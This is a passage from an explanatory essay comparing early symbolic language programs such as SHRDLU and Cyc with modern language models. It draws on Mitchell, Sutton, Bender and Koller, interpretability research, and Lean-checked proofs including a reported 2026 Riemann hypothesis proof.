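She gives an example from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The answer is 190, because small kiwis still count. A solver that assumes it must use every number may subtract the five and answer 185. In 2025 the Apple researchers found that irrelevant details like this made every model they tested do substantially worse. Those models are older than the best ones of late 2026, so the result is better evidence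 that models can fail this way than of how often they do now.

In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell argued that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition and should borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. The interview mentions a horse, Clever Hans, that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with a hoof. A psychologist discovered that Hans could answer only when he could see someone who knew the answer, because that person's posture changed slightly at the right number of taps.

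Mitchell's 2026 position is narrower than her 2021 one and easier to defend. Her 2021 comparison with AI's springs and winters suggested that progress would stall. The jaggedness she described in 2026 is compatible with very rapid progress, but it means that when a model passes a test, it is harder to predict what else the model can do.

### Learning in place of writing

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn from rewards, drew the opposite lesson from AI's history in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He described a pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Eventually a more general method overtakes the program by using much more computing power for search or learning.

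In speech recognition, for example, writing out the necessary knowledge seemed impossible in the 1980s, according to Popescu-Belis, because speakers vary and neighbouring sounds affect each other. The statistical systems that took over had one part to estimate which speech sounds a recording contained, another to estimate which words those sounds could form, and a third, a simple language model, to estimate which sequence of words was most likely. "Recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound much alike, but the first is far more common, so the system could choose it by counting, without a hand-written rule.

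Sutton's argument, applied to language, is that the early programs stalled because people had to write knowledge into them by hand, and that learning from data removes this limit. If both premises are true, the failure of SHRDLU and Cyc is no reason to expect neural networks to fail.

The evidence for the first premise is good but incomplete. SPATTER outperformed a hand-written grammar, and Cyc took far more labour than Lenat had forecast. But hand-written knowledge was only part of SHRDLU's problem, since its parser also had no way to weigh one uncertain reading against another. And because FASTUS attempted less than TACITUS, it did far better, even though its patterns were written by hand.

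In *Towards Explainable and Language-Agnostic LLMs*, Saba (2023) thinks people have misread what the success of neural networks proves. In his view, the old symbolic approach failed because it worked from the top down, imposing theories of language and the world that nobody had established. Neural models worked from the bottom up, learning from how people use words. Saba argues that a symbolic program could also work from the bottom up, and that its conclusions would be easier to inspect.

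He suggests starting with which descriptions make sense for which things. People speak of a delicious apple and a delicious cake but not of a delicious Thursday, so apples and cakes probably belong to a common category, such as food. "Heavy" applies to physical things in general, and "hungry" only to living ones. If everything that can be hungry can also be heavy, living things are a kind of physical thing. A program could build a hierarchy of categories by comparing the sets of things that many different descriptions apply to.

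Saba is right that learning from data and using a neural network are separate choices. But he chose his examples by hand, and ordinary text would contain awkward cases, such as newspaper reports of heavy silences and markets hungry for good news. The program would have to decide which uses were figurative, and Wilks and Dreyfus thought rules handled exceptions like these badly. Neural networks are so far the only bottom-up method to have worked across nearly every subject.

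Saba also claimed that some of GPT-4's errors came from its architecture and that making the model larger would not remove them. For example, Aristotle was Alexander the Great's tutor, but someone can wonder whether Aristotle was Alexander's tutor without wondering whether Alexander's tutor was Alexander's tutor. GPT-4 replaced "Aristotle" with "Alexander's tutor" and reached the absurd conclusion that the person was wondering whether Alexander's tutor was Alexander's tutor. If Saba is right, later models with the same architecture should still make this error, which makes his claim testable.

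### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton himself has questioned how well his second premise fits language models. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that they use enormous amounts of computing power, but pointed out that they also take in enormous amounts of human knowledge as text, and that the internet contains a limited supply of it. He said that they imitate what people say and have no goal in the world, so they can't be corrected by succeeding or failing at one. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would make those models another example of his bitter lesson.

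People also supply knowledge after the initial training. Mitchell notes that AI companies employ thousands of workers to judge models' responses. Judging responses is much easier than writing Cyc's rules, because a worker can prefer one answer to another without being able to explain why. Dreyfus thought experts could not state their knowledge as rules, but they don't have to do that to compare answers. Workers still have to recognise a good answer.

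Since Sutton wrote his essay, developers have trained models on mathematical and programming problems by having them make many attempts and reinforcing those a program marks as correct. Such a model can find solutions that nobody wrote down. Where an automatic check exists, this answers part of Sutton's objection, but the rest remains because a released model usually keeps the same adjustable numbers however many conversations it has. It can use information from earlier in a conversation or from stored notes, but it does not normally retrain itself on the outcomes of its conversations.

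People therefore no longer have to write the rules, and that labour was one major reason symbolic programs did not scale. A model can still lack knowledge that people have not written down and that no automatic check can supply.

### The octopus and the bear

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist, argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. They distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which they define as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate. What speakers intend to communicate usually concerns something outside language. A system trained only on form has no access to these intentions, so in their view it cannot learn how form relates to them.

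Bender and Koller illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and, knowing nothing about the islands, learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. Its small talk is convincing. Then the other islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it cannot suggest anything. Bender and Koller gave a similar request to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and its replies were useless.

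This argument fits some of the old programs better than others. SIR would have worked equally well with invented words. SHRDLU, however, linked "block" and "pick up" to simulated objects it could move. By Bender and Koller's definition, SHRDLU had a link between words and things outside language that a model trained only on text lacks, yet it did not scale. The lack of such a link therefore cannot be the general reason the early programs stalled. If it is a problem for language models, that has to be argued on other grounds.

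Modern models can give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller could reply that these models have read a lot about both, while the octopus had read nothing relevant. But they would then concede that text can carry practical information about things a system has never touched. The argument would then show more about whether a model's words refer to anything than about what the model can do.

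Beckmann and Queloz use research on models' internal workings to answer the related charge that models only match surface patterns. In one of Anthropic's models, Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a pattern of internal activity, called a "feature", that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. The evidence came in three parts:

1. The feature responded to many descriptions of the bridge, in different languages, and also to pictures of it.
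2. It responded most strongly only to that bridge, and at most weakly to other bridges or San Francisco landmarks.
3. When the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

The third result matters most because it shows that the feature affected what the model wrote. A program that only counted word sequences would have no single setting connecting a French description, a photograph and an English nickname.

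In another experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. They found that its internal activity recorded which pieces were on which squares. When they altered that record, the network's next moves changed to suit the altered board. The network had learned a usable model of the game's state, much as SHRDLU's database kept track of its blocks.

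A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that the Othello network's internal record is about a board. Beckmann and Queloz discuss one answer, that training selects internal states for the job they do. If a feature's job is to track the bridge, using it for something else is an error, and having correct and incorrect uses is part of what makes something a concept. Philosophers disagree about whether this is enough to make an internal state about something.

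The disagreement is partly about how people attach meaning to words. In *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?*, Downes (2026) comments on interviews in which Bender and other experts contrast human and machine intelligence. He complains that the experts do not explain how people do this, and suspects that they do not know. Without an explanation, it is hard to say exactly what machines lack, but that does not show that machines attach meaning to words too.

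*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) limits the question to the meanings of words and sentences to make it more manageable, using the theories of Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. Frege distinguished an expression's reference, the thing it refers to, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "Aristotle" and "the tutor of Alexander the Great" have the same reference but different senses. Text contains a lot of information about how such descriptions connect with each other, so the case against language models is stronger for reference than for sense.

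The argument that a system receiving only text can never learn meaning also applies to fewer systems than it did in 2020. Claude 3 Sonnet was trained on pictures too, and models that write programs can run them and receive the results. Mitchell still sees an important difference between such models and people, who explore the world with their bodies and care about the consequences. That difference may explain some unhumanlike errors, but this is a separate argument from the one about text.

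### Adding a symbolic checker

In 2023 Lenat and Marcus proposed joining the two traditions in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*. They thought language models were fluent and broad but unreliable, while Cyc could reason through long chains and show its steps. A system like Cyc could reject a model's false statements, and the model could suggest new assertions for Cyc.

Mathematics now has something close to this. Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Here are two very simple claims:

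```
example : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
example : 2 + 2 = 5 := rfl
```

The word "rfl" makes Lean compute both sides and check that they match. Lean accepts the first line and rejects the second. For a harder theorem, a language model writes a proof, Lean reports any steps that do not follow, and the model tries again. The model can guess freely because Lean rejects invalid proofs.

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code. In the title, Aaronson makes fun of the phrase "stochastic parrots", which Bender and others used for language models in 2021.

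In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubts that it will generalise. Alpöge guided the work for months, and it relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds or even thousands of people had built over several years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compares the proof to the victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which was astonishing but led to little outside chess.

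The comparison with Deep Blue fits Lean better than it fits Claude. Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes letters and summarises news reports. But Marcus is right about the checker. When Claude summarises a report about a bombing, it has no equivalent of Lean to check the summary, so an error may go unnoticed.

The Riemann proof also resembles Lenat's unfulfilled plan for Cyc, in which the program would eventually add most of the knowledge itself. In the proof, people had written about two million lines, and the models produced roughly eight times as many. Lean could check every line, but no program can check a rule such as "parents love their children" in the same way, because the rule has exceptions and depends on facts about the world.

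Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement means what a person intended. If someone translates an English claim into the wrong formula, Lean will still accept a valid proof of that formula. LUNAR had the same problem when it turned a geologist's question into a query. Experts can check the short formal statement of a famous theorem by hand, but thousands of ordinary requests need a person or program to translate them reliably, which was the hardest part for symbolic programs.

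Programming is an intermediate case. A compiler can reject code that breaks the rules of a programming language, and tests can catch many mistakes, but a program that passes its tests may still not do what its user wanted. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, Marcus argues that AI companies publicly maintain that scaling is enough but have quietly adopted symbolic methods, for example in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

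That is a fair criticism of anyone who says a useful system needs only a bare network, but it is weaker support for Lenat's approach. If running a compiler counts as a symbolic method, almost every practical AI system combines networks with symbolic methods, and few people would object. Sutton's warning applies to systems whose builders build in knowledge about how to solve problems. Lean contains rules for recognising a valid proof, but the model still has to find one. So far, the clearest successes have come from symbolic programs that check a network's work, and there is much less evidence that a large hand-written store of common sense would help.

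### 1970 and 2026 compared

| | Around 1970 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of subject | One small subject for each program | One model for most subjects that people write about |
| Untrained users | Few, usually with limits on what they could ask | The general public |
| Cost of a new subject | New rules, and often a new program | Often just instructions, but more for specialised work |
| Independent testing | Almost none | Regular tests by outside groups |
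| Selective reporting | Chosen sentences | Chosen benchmarks and setups |

The analogy fails on breadth, because a single language model can translate a letter, write a program and answer questions about moon rocks, which no combination of STUDENT, SIR and SHRDLU could have done. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the term "AI" covers separate systems for folding proteins, playing chess and translating text, which creates the illusion of one flexible machine. That is a fair criticism of the term rather than the abilities of a single model. Bender also criticises researchers for treating a large or varied collection of tests as proof of general ability. This objection is harder to dismiss, because Epoch found that two models with similar benchmark scores performed very differently on Epoch's own work.

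Habitability has improved greatly in one sense, because people no longer have to discover which of two ordinary wordings a system accepts. But users still have to guess where a system's abilities end, and fluent answers can make this harder. PLANES users usually noticed when it had answered the wrong question. But Mitchell points out that a model can produce a confident-sounding summary of a book that does not exist, and a reader who has never heard of the book may believe it.

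Moving a language model to a new subject now takes so little work that the analogy mostly fails here too. Nobody has to list the adjectives that may come before each noun, as LDC-1's installers did. Some of the effort returns when the results have to be dependable. Mathlib took years to build, and a hospital that wants to use a model for a new purpose still has to find out how often it is wrong. Most of the effort with the old systems went into getting any answer at all, while more of the effort with a language model goes into checking its answers.

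Independent testing is another clear difference. Outsiders now test leading models on new problems and publish the failures, which nobody did for SHRDLU. Hardly anyone measured performance in 1970. Many people now do, but they argue about what the measurements mean. In CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a conversation with Mitchell, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says researchers need to "completely reboot" their idea of what it means to evaluate an AI system, and should look at much more than accuracy.

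The analogy holds best for selective reporting. Builders of early programs printed the sentences their programs had handled correctly. Mitchell writes that companies announcing a new model usually feature the benchmarks on which it beats its competitors. A chart of benchmark scores is better evidence than twenty chosen sentences, since each score covers many questions, including the ones the model got wrong. But readers still do not see the benchmarks the company left out. Unlike SHRDLU's readers, though, they can usually try the model themselves. Petrick had to ask Winograd in 1976 how SHRDLU would handle some new sentences.
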